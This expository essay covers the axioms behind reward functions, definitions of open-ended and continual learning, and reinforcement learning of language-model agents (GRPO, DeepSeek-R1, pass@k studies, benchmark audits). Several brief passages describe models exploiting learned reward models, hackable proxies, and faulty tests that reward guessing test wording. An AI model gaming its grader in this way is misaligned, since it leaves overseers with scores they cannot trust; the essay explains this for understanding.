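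| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety before price in every case |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can shrink a preference about what follows but not reverse it | Wanting dinner to differ from lunch |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that a preference satisfies them exactly when it amounts to maximising the expected value of a number called utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct this utility. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If a traveller thinks a one-stop flight is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of a direct flight, the best outcome, and a 10% chance of no trip, the worst, the one-stop flight gets 0.9.

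Breaking an axiom can be reasonable. Suppose a company wants the best trips it can get at an average cost of at most $500. It rejects a $600 trip with a quality of 8 in favour of a $500 trip with a quality of 5. Now suppose that in either case, half the travellers will take a $300 trip with a quality of 6 instead. The plan with the $600 trip then costs $450 on average and has an average quality of 7, while the other costs $400 and has a quality of 5.5. Both fit the budget, so the company now prefers the first. Adding the same alternative to both options has reversed its choice, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that goals that limit an average can also violate the continuity axiom.

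The safety-first traveller violates continuity because, for them, no saving is worth even a tiny extra risk of a crash. Few people follow this rule, since driving to a cheaper shop carries some risk. A designer can often replace the rule with a very large penalty for accidents.

#### The fifth axiom

The fifth axiom is about time. Write t·A for event t followed by history A, and u for utility. The axiom requires that

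u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The event may make the difference between A and B matter less, but the better one stays at least as good. If γ is 1, the axiom has a simple everyday test. Someone with an equal chance of going to a concert or a lecture must not care which of them comes with an hour's queue beforehand.

Wanting variety breaks the axiom. A diner who wants variety prefers pasta for dinner after curry for lunch, and curry for dinner after pasta for lunch. Whichever dinner the diner prefers when lunch is ignored, at least one of these lunches reverses that preference, or creates one if the diner was indifferent. Multiplying by γ can do neither. The napkin task fails for the same reason.

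If all five axioms hold, there is a reward r for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h that follows. This is the ordinary return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already found a closely related result for preferences that ignore the past when comparing futures. Their version also allows multipliers above 1, so an event can make everything after it matter more.

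Avoiding risk can also break the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives an agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives exactly 1. If the goal subtracts more than 2 points from the average for each unit of variance, the second plan is better, so the right choice depends on the first number. A Markov reward can express this goal only if the state records that number.

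#### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The fifth axiom is unnecessary if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. After history h, the designer gives each new event t a reward of

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add these rewards up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with a potential-based hint, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of an empty one. Any goal that satisfies the first four axioms therefore has a reward. For example, the diner's reward for pasta can be 1 after curry and 0 after pasta.

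The drawback of this freedom is that both the agent and whoever calculates the reward must remember the history. Otherwise the agent can't tell which action will earn the reward. If 10 different things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, far too many to learn about one by one. A short summary of the history, such as what the diner had for lunch, is often enough, but someone has to know what to include in it.

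The theorem also assumes that the designer can already rank every gamble. Bowling and colleagues point out that the inconsistent choices psychologists observe in people don't refute the hypothesis, because people may have consistent goals and pursue them badly. But a designer who learns a reward from people's choices can't observe those goals directly. Even a designer who knows that a correct reward exists may use a slightly wrong one, and almost every imperfect proxy is hackable.

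### Goals that people decline to compare

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan object to the first axiom, completeness. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks how we could compare values such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them incomparable. Suppose someone can't choose between a career in music and one in law. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would lead them to choose law. If the money makes no difference, the careers may be incomparable, and giving both a utility of 0.7 would misdescribe the person's view.

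A defender of the hypothesis can reply that an agent has to act. A city's planning software must recommend either the park or the clinic, and either choice will look like a preference. The software therefore needs some way of deciding, but this doesn't show that the people who wanted both had ranked them. With a single reward, the designer ranks the two for them, perhaps without noticing. *Three Dogmas* recommends recognising what rewards rule out and being open to other ways of describing goals, not abandoning rewards.

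### What makes a world open-ended?

Even when a goal has a good reward, the agent may have little to learn from its environment. Researchers have called many systems open-ended without defining the term, and three recent definitions have different requirements.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines open-endedness by novelty alone. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at every point, it will later produce something new to that observer. The observer can be a person or a program, and the new thing can be a goal, a behaviour or a reward function. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, so nobody can confirm in a finite time that a process is open-ended.

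Sigaud and colleagues deliberately chose this minimal definition, and they give an example of a trivial process that meets it, in which an agent is told to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. To exclude such processes, they suggest requiring either observers who count only substantial changes as new or a process that keeps producing new kinds of goal. Under the second requirement, an agent might move from counting to building and then to trading.

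Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, require learnability as well as novelty. The system produces a series of items, such as an agent's successive policies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is some T′ after T with

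E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

For instance, an observer who has seen 10 policies might predict the 11th with an error of 2 and the 20th with an error of 5, so the 20th is harder to predict. After seeing 19, the observer might predict the 20th with an error of only 1, so the policies in between were informative. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros that we should be surprised "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

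Learnability rules out some kinds of empty novelty. A noisy TV stops being novel once the observer knows how random it is. One that switches to arbitrary new channels stays novel, but the observer learns nothing that helps predict the next channel. The counting goals also stop being novel if the observer can work out the rule, because the next number is then easy to predict.

Whether a system counts as open-ended still depends on the observer. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse can't learn from a system's aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in them. The answer also depends on the time span. A person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles may find them open-ended until they start to forget earlier articles they need for the later ones. AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so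 Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

By this definition, AlphaGo's training was open-ended for human players. AlphaGo's policies surprised experts, who could learn from them and improve, but it kept finding policies that beat them. Go is a closed environment with a fixed reward for winning, but the definition applies to the learner and its environment together, so a closed environment can be part of an open-ended system, at least for a while.

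### Measuring useful information

Neither definition requires the agent to get better at anything. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) point out that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable policies without gaining information that improves its performance. They instead consider how much information an agent needs to reach a given reward.

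They work with bandits, the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and then faces the same choice again. The action doesn't change the situation, but at first the agent doesn't know some fact θ about the environment, such as which machine pays best.

The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent's choice must contain to earn ρ on average:

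B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how closely the choice of action is tied to the unknown fact. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats, which use natural logarithms. One bit, the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, is ln 2 nats, or about 0.69. Strictly, B is the greatest lower bound, since some environments have no exact minimum.

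Suppose there are 1,000 buttons, and one of them, equally likely to be any, pays 1. Pressing at random earns 0.001 on average and needs no information. Pressing the right button every time needs

ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats,

or about 10 bits, which is enough to pick out one button from 1,000.

With 1,000 actions, the bit-equivalent can never exceed 6.9 nats, whatever the rewards are. An action can't contain more information about the world than it takes to specify the action:

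I(θ; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ ln 1000,

where H(A) is the uncertainty about which action the agent will choose. If each button pays an exact amount with endless decimal places, the agent gains infinite information by pressing one, but nearly all of it is useless for choosing a button.

Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its expected rewards growing at least in proportion to the number of rounds. An environment with 1,000 actions fails because its bit-equivalent is capped. Infinitely many actions aren't enough either if their average rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. After T rounds, the agent has tried at most T actions, so the average bit-equivalent is at most ln T, which is 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds and only 13.8 after a million. Unlimited growth in rewards isn't enough either. If the agent already knows that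 action n gives a reward of n, it can get as much reward as it likes without learning anything.

#### The insatiable bandit

Their example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable" bandit. We can picture it as an endless row of switches. Each has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches are worth more than 0. Every round starts with all the switches off. The agent then turns on any finite set of them and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

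An agent that knew the values of the first 100 switches would turn on the 16 or so with positive values and earn about 8.3 on average. If it knew 200, it would earn about 16.7. Turning on an unknown switch loses 1 on average, so the agent can earn more only by learning more. To earn an average of μ per switch, it needs at least (μ + 1)²/2 nats of information for each switch it turns on. This is never less than 2μ, so each unit of expected reward takes at least 2 nats.

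Not every learner will make use of an open-ended environment. Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, draws a random guess at the hidden values from the agent's current beliefs, then acts as if the guess were true. Among 1,000 untried switches, about 159 will look good in the guess. Because the guess contains no information about their real values, turning them on loses about 159 on average. With an endless row of switches, the method would try to turn on infinitely many.

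Restricting the agent to a fixed number of switches avoids these losses but restores the cap. Ten switches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed 10 ln 2, again about 6.9 nats. Zhu and Van Roy restrict Thompson sampling to the first few switches and add more as the agent learns. They proved that, with a suitable schedule, the bit-equivalent grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that no agent can do better than proportional growth.

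The reward rule and the hidden values in this bandit never change, yet the agent never runs out of useful things to learn. **A fixed reward does not by itself end learning.** Learning ends in the 1,000-button problem because there are too few actions, and in the restricted version of the insatiable bandit because the designer has told the agent to ignore most of the switches. Changing the reward would not remove either limit.

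Zhu and Van Roy also proved that a version with a limited reward is open-ended. In this version, the agent earns either 0 or 1, and the chance of earning 1 rises with the total value x of its switches as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At a total of 10, the agent already earns 1 in all but about one round in 22,000. It can keep acquiring information that raises its reward, but the improvements soon become too small for most people to care about. The environment still counts as open-ended because their definition measures how much the agent needs to know, not how much the improvement is worth.

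A row of switches is also a very simple world, where actions have no lasting consequences and learning about one switch doesn't help with the next. A programmer who learns to read error messages, by contrast, can use that skill on every later project. Zhu and Van Roy leave environments with states, or with rules that change, to future work. Their agent also needs a schedule for adding switches, which may be hard to choose when the designer doesn't know the problem's structure. The bandit thus proves that fixed rewards and endless learning are compatible, but it can't show whether the web or a code repository offers endless useful learning to an actual agent.

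### When the best agents never stop learning

*Three Dogmas* also criticises the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

The formal definition starts with a set of base behaviours and a learning rule that picks one of them for each possible history. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates it, an agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one base behaviour for good. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

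Whether an agent is still learning depends partly on which base behaviours we choose. Suppose the exit of a corridor moves between the two ends at unpredictable times, and the base behaviours are "always go left" and "always go right". The best agent keeps switching between them, so it never stops learning. But if the set also includes "keep going the way that last worked, and turn round when it fails", an agent can follow that behaviour forever and count as having stopped learning.

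Sigaud and colleagues object that such an agent may switch forever between a few behaviours without learning anything new. If the world keeps returning to the same few arrangements, an agent with enough memory could learn them all and then stop learning. They add that the definition's examples all involve changing environments. The insatiable bandit shows that change isn't necessary, because its hidden values stay the same and an agent still does worse if it settles on a fixed set of switches.

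Limited memory is another reason to keep learning in an unchanging world. Suppose a delivery robot can store only one number, the force it uses to push doors. Doors in the north wing of a building need a force of 2, and those in the south wing need a force of 8. The best fixed setting is 5, which gives a squared error of 9 at every door. A robot that adjusts after each door has an error of 36 at the first door of a new wing and 0 after that. If it visits 100 doors before changing wings, its average error is 0.36. The robot therefore does better by forgetting the old force and learning the new one each time it changes wings, even though the building never changes. If it could store a second number and tell the wings apart, it could keep both settings and stop learning.

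Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 that real agents are always in the position of the smaller robot. According to their "big world" hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that no agent can represent all of it. Faster computers may not change this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to represent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) develops the idea by treating the agent as a computation embedded in the world.

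*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in the same year. Under the Platonic hypothesis, models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. Learned simulators might then become accurate enough that an agent trained in one could act in the real world without further practice. If the big world hypothesis is right, the agent will have to keep deciding what to remember and forget for as long as it operates.

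## 2022–2026: language models trained by reinforcement in digital environments

The theory does not establish whether a website or a code repository can keep a real agent learning. Since 2022 developers have increasingly trained language models in these environments. A language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2022 OpenAI released models that it had trained to follow instructions by reinforcement learning, using a learned reward model to grade their outputs. Developers then turned to tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with one right answer, and later to tasks in which the model clicks, types and runs commands.

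### How a language model becomes a policy

For a language-model agent, the transcript so far serves as the state, and the next stretch of text is the action. Some of that text is an answer to the user. Some is a tool call, a command in a set format that a surrounding program, the harness, recognises and carries out. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write the transcript at step t as

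hₜ = (x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where x is the task, each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model draws its next action from π(aₜ | hₜ), the harness runs it, and the result joins the transcript as oₜ₊₁.

Suppose a traveller asks the travel assistant for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. The assistant writes a search command, and the harness sends it to the booking site and returns a list of flights as text. The assistant can see the request, its command and the list when it chooses its next action. It can't see everything that matters, such as how many seats are left, so the problem is partially observable. A grader that reads the whole transcript can reward behaviour that depends on earlier steps, such as matching the return flight to the outward one.

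A language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, and its first attempts are often sensible, whereas an Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random. The language model also takes its goal in words, so a new sentence is enough to set a new task, although someone still has to supply a grader for it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a large share of mathematics and code. They credit this training with giving the model plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have picked up some of its reasoning from them.

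Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used invented string puzzles in which a model had to apply a chain of four operations, such as rotating a word or shifting its letters. It reports that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, because the model almost never solved a puzzle. After a warm-up on worked examples, accuracy was about 40% in one version of the puzzle and 48% in another. Reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50% and 61%, with half as much training text.

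### Learning from a group of attempts

The usual method for checkable tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the dominant algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It samples its tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
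2. A program grades each attempt, typically with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The learning rule compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.
4. It makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

The comparison gives attempt i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

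Suppose the model makes four attempts and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Successes in four attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
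| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore gets a large weight in the update. This is the policy gradient from the corridor example, with the group's average in place of the baseline b. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate the baseline. This is hard because the network must predict from half a solution whether the whole will be right. GRPO doesn't need this network. It keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can change the policy and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

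Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a solution contains nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely. The good steps should also appear in successful attempts, so these errors in credit tend to average out over many groups, but this takes a lot of attempts.

The case in the table's first row is more serious. When every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, which is the same sparse reward problem as in the 1990s. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 600 does.

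### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that a model could get better at mathematics by writing out long chains of reasoning, but OpenAI published few details of how it trained the model. In January 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek published a method for training a model to reason this way. They started with a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions, because they thought imitation might limit what the model tried. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

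The reward gave equal weight to two checks. The first compared the answer with a known result or ran code against tests. The second checked that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. Neither assessed the quality of the reasoning. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training.

Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 problems with 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored lower than either. The solutions grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though it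 had no direct reward for doing so. Some of the improvement came from doubling the maximum length of an attempt after 8,200 updates, when performance jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore went through several more stages of training, including imitation of readable examples and a reward for staying in one language. The designers accepted slightly worse task performance in exchange for this consistency, which the original reward had not measured.

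R1 is closer to a solver of long written problems than to an agent in the sense used here. It couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. This may be why R1 improved much less there than in mathematics.

### Training over many turns

Later work lets the model act, read the result and act again before the grader scores the outcome. Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after such training on four kinds of task: writing code over several turns, calling tools, querying databases, and crossing a grid in the game FrozenLake. The trained models finished more tasks when they had plenty of turns, but with few turns their advantage shrank, and on some tasks they did worse than before training.

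To compare single decisions, the researchers then put both models in the same situation, drew 16 actions from each and compared the averages. On FrozenLake, as for the corridor, they could compute the exact value of every action. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% in the coding task. But when the researchers first inserted a mistake, it did better in 65.7% and 67.3% of situations, respectively. It also finished more of these damaged tasks, 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in coding.

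Better recovery can explain both results. Suppose a task has ten steps and each goes wrong 10% of the time. An agent that never recovers finishes 35% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes finishes 60% of the time, although its first try at each step is no better. Each repair takes extra turns, so if the second agent has exactly ten turns, it also finishes only 35% of the time.

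This behaviour is more agent-like, and the reward encouraged it. The reward depends only on the final result, so a careless step isn't penalised if there is time to fix it. In the coding task, the average reward for finishing rose by 0.331 during training, while the quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues got steadier results by varying the number of turns during training, which also reduced the decline in single-step quality.

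### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

In these experiments, a base model is the model before reinforcement learning. If training only makes the base model's best behaviour more frequent, the base model should match the trained one given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2%. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

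| Attempts per problem | 1 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@k | 6% | 36% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| Trained model, pass@k | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models overtook their trained versions as the number of attempts per problem increased. The paper tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within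 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. Six learning algorithms gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to GRPO. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning easier to draw out of the base model but does not create new reasoning.

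#### Lucky answers

One objection is that the base model may have guessed some of its correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes the general point that large numbers of attempts can produce accidental successes. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in one set of school mathematics. For 24 of the 25 problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

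Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model could not have seen those problems.

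The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers. Their main comparison used one pair of models, and the judge can make mistakes. Their result still weakens the claim that the base model could already do everything the trained one does, at least on hard problems.

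Their explanation is that an answer-only reward favours sound reasoning on average, but only when sound reasoning gives right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, for example 90% of the time rather than 10%. In their own training run, many correct answers to easy problems still had flawed reasoning behind them, which the reward could not correct.

#### Tests with known ingredients

It is hard to tell what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this difficulty by inventing an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and teaching a small model to solve problems in it. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model learned only to work forward, another only backward, and a third learned both but used one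 or the other at random. All three solved about 80% of the short problems.

The models' results then diverged during reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem, though it also got better at carrying out each method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear in any of the models.

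Combining known skills may count as a new ability, and results on this differ with the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed when a problem needed two together. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made of two linked parts and tested them on problems with three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69.39% right, compared with 40.27% after training on the original single problems. The models in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) learned to combine given numbers to reach a target. They could also handle longer lists and unfamiliar arrangements, but some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

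The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when a model had first learned to imitate solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model, it raised both single-attempt accuracy and the share of questions solved within 32 attempts.

Worked solutions from a teacher can also raise the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a few worked solutions to such problems and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved in 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training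 lowered it by 0.5. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation, because the models got the new methods from the teacher's solutions and reinforcement learning then made their use of those methods reliable.

#### The dispute over agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that many turns of interaction might provide the new experience that single answers lack. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, supports this. The trained agent did better than the original at every number of attempts and solved some problems that the original had failed 16 times. But this is weak evidence that the original couldn't solve them, because an agent with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found that their trained agents did better at every number of attempts they tried.

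*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in most cases. It compared 14 publicly available base models with the finished versions that developers had made from them, on three agent benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per task. The base models needed a harness that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. With it, a 31-billion-parameter base model completed 87.6% of tasks in an online shop at least once, compared with 56.0% for its finished version. However, the finished version completed 26.0% of tasks on every attempt, while the base model completed none that consistently.

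Zhu and colleagues tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning on the task in question, whereas Oh and colleagues tested finished models that had already gone through general training. The models' makers had not fully disclosed the details of that training, which included imitation as well as reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main tests. They did find some sharpening when they trained agents on a single task, so the undisclosed training can't account for all of the sharpening.

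The evidence suggests that most of the gain comes from making existing behaviour more reliable. Models can learn to combine skills in new ways if the training problems require it, but clear cases of a wholly new strategy are rare without outside examples. How much this matters depends on the use. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can try 128 times and keep the one proof that works. A travel assistant can't keep booking flights until one is right, so a model that succeeds every time on fewer tasks may be more useful for that job.

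### Inside a software environment

A text problem and its answer fit on one line, but an environment for an agent has more parts, and each can go wrong. Suppose an agent has to tidy a spreadsheet on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state a program can save and restore.

| Part | In the spreadsheet task | A fault that would mislead training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A saved desktop with the file open | The file contains no duplicates |
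| Tools | Mouse, keyboard and screenshots | The save window never opens |
| Task text | "Remove the duplicate rows and save the file" | Rows differ in one column, and the text doesn't mention it |
| Time limit | 30 actions | Removing the rows takes 40 |
| Grader | A script that compares the saved file with the right one | The script rejects the right rows in a different order |
| Reset | Restoring the saved desktop | A finished file from the last attempt is still there |

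OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used it for training as well as testing. For each update, the agent tried 12 tasks eight times each. It could take up to 30 steps per attempt in training and 50 in the final test. The eight attempts at a task can be compared only if they start from the same state, so this method needs a dependable reset.

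When the reward model and tasks were kept fixed, the agent's success rate rose from 40.4% to 48.3% on the kinds of task it had practised. It rose from 16.1% to 19.8% on browser tasks and tasks spanning several programs, which were left out of training. The paper reports 230 training tasks and 230 test tasks of the familiar kinds, so the two sets may overlap, and the first gain may partly reflect practice on the test itself. The smaller gain on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence of how much the agent's learning carried over to new tasks.

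### Where the tasks come from

People can write each task and its grader by hand. This gives them control, but changing the goal usually also means writing a new grading script. Wang and colleagues prepared altered versions for only 47 of their 230 training tasks, each with its own checking files.

Drawing tasks from existing work takes less effort. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses bug reports from public code repositories. The agent gets the code as it was before the fix, and the grader runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Another method automatically inserts bugs into working code. In 2025, the SWE-smith project used this method to make about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories.

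Programs can also build new problems from old ones. *Composition-RL* joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. For example, a model might count the primes below 20 and then work out how many eggs fit in that many boxes of 12. The program can check the final answer, 96, without a person solving the problem. Language models can also write whole tasks or make existing ones easier or harder, but a faulty grader is then likely to go unnoticed, as with the generated worlds for game agents.

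Little reliable public information exists on what companies pay for environments. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that leaders at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Suppliers include start-ups such as Mechanize and older data companies such as Surge AI and Mercor. The price of a task also excludes the computing needed to train on it. Wen and colleagues needed 32 specialised chips for more than two weeks to repeat one published training run in mathematics, where grading an answer takes almost no time.

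### Progress, and what the scores count

WebArena, released in 2023, gave agents 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum and other websites. The best agent at the time used GPT-4 and completed 14% of them, while people completed 78%. On OSWorld in 2024, the best agent completed 12% and people completed 72%. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 58% on WebArena and 38% on OSWorld for an agent it had trained partly by reinforcement learning. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of OSWorld, roughly the human level.

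These figures mostly count tasks completed in full, and scores that give partial credit can be much higher. If a task has five parts and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it earns 90% of the credit on average but finishes the whole task only 59% of the time. If one of the five parts is saving the file, an agent that does the other four but never saves could earn 80% of the credit without finishing a single task.

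Partial credit is useful in training because it lets GRPO distinguish between failed attempts. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications. An application received a reward of 0 if its code was invalid, 0.1 if the code was valid but wouldn't run, and between 0.2 and 1 if it ran, depending on how many requirements it met. The final model passed 41.25% of the tasks in one benchmark, 14.40 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. It scored 76.19 on another benchmark, which measures the quality of each application rather than the percentage that work.

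#### Tests that reject correct work

A pass-or-fail score is only as accurate as the tests behind it. In 2024 OpenAI had people screen SWE-bench for unfair problems, which produced a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any faults in the 362 problems outside the audit. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Another OpenAI audit that year found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro.

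Scores understate a capable model's ability when tests are faulty and overstate it when the model has memorized solutions. The two faults can also combine, because a model that has memorized the original repair may use the exact function name or error message that an unfair test requires.

The same fault does more damage if the tests serve as the reward. Suppose two of four attempts repair a bug correctly, but the test accepts only the one that happens to use a particular error message. GRPO gives the accepted attempt an advantage of 1.73 and the other correct attempt −0.58, the same as the two that failed to repair the bug. Repeated over many such problems, this would teach the model to guess the test's wording.

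### What these environments leave out

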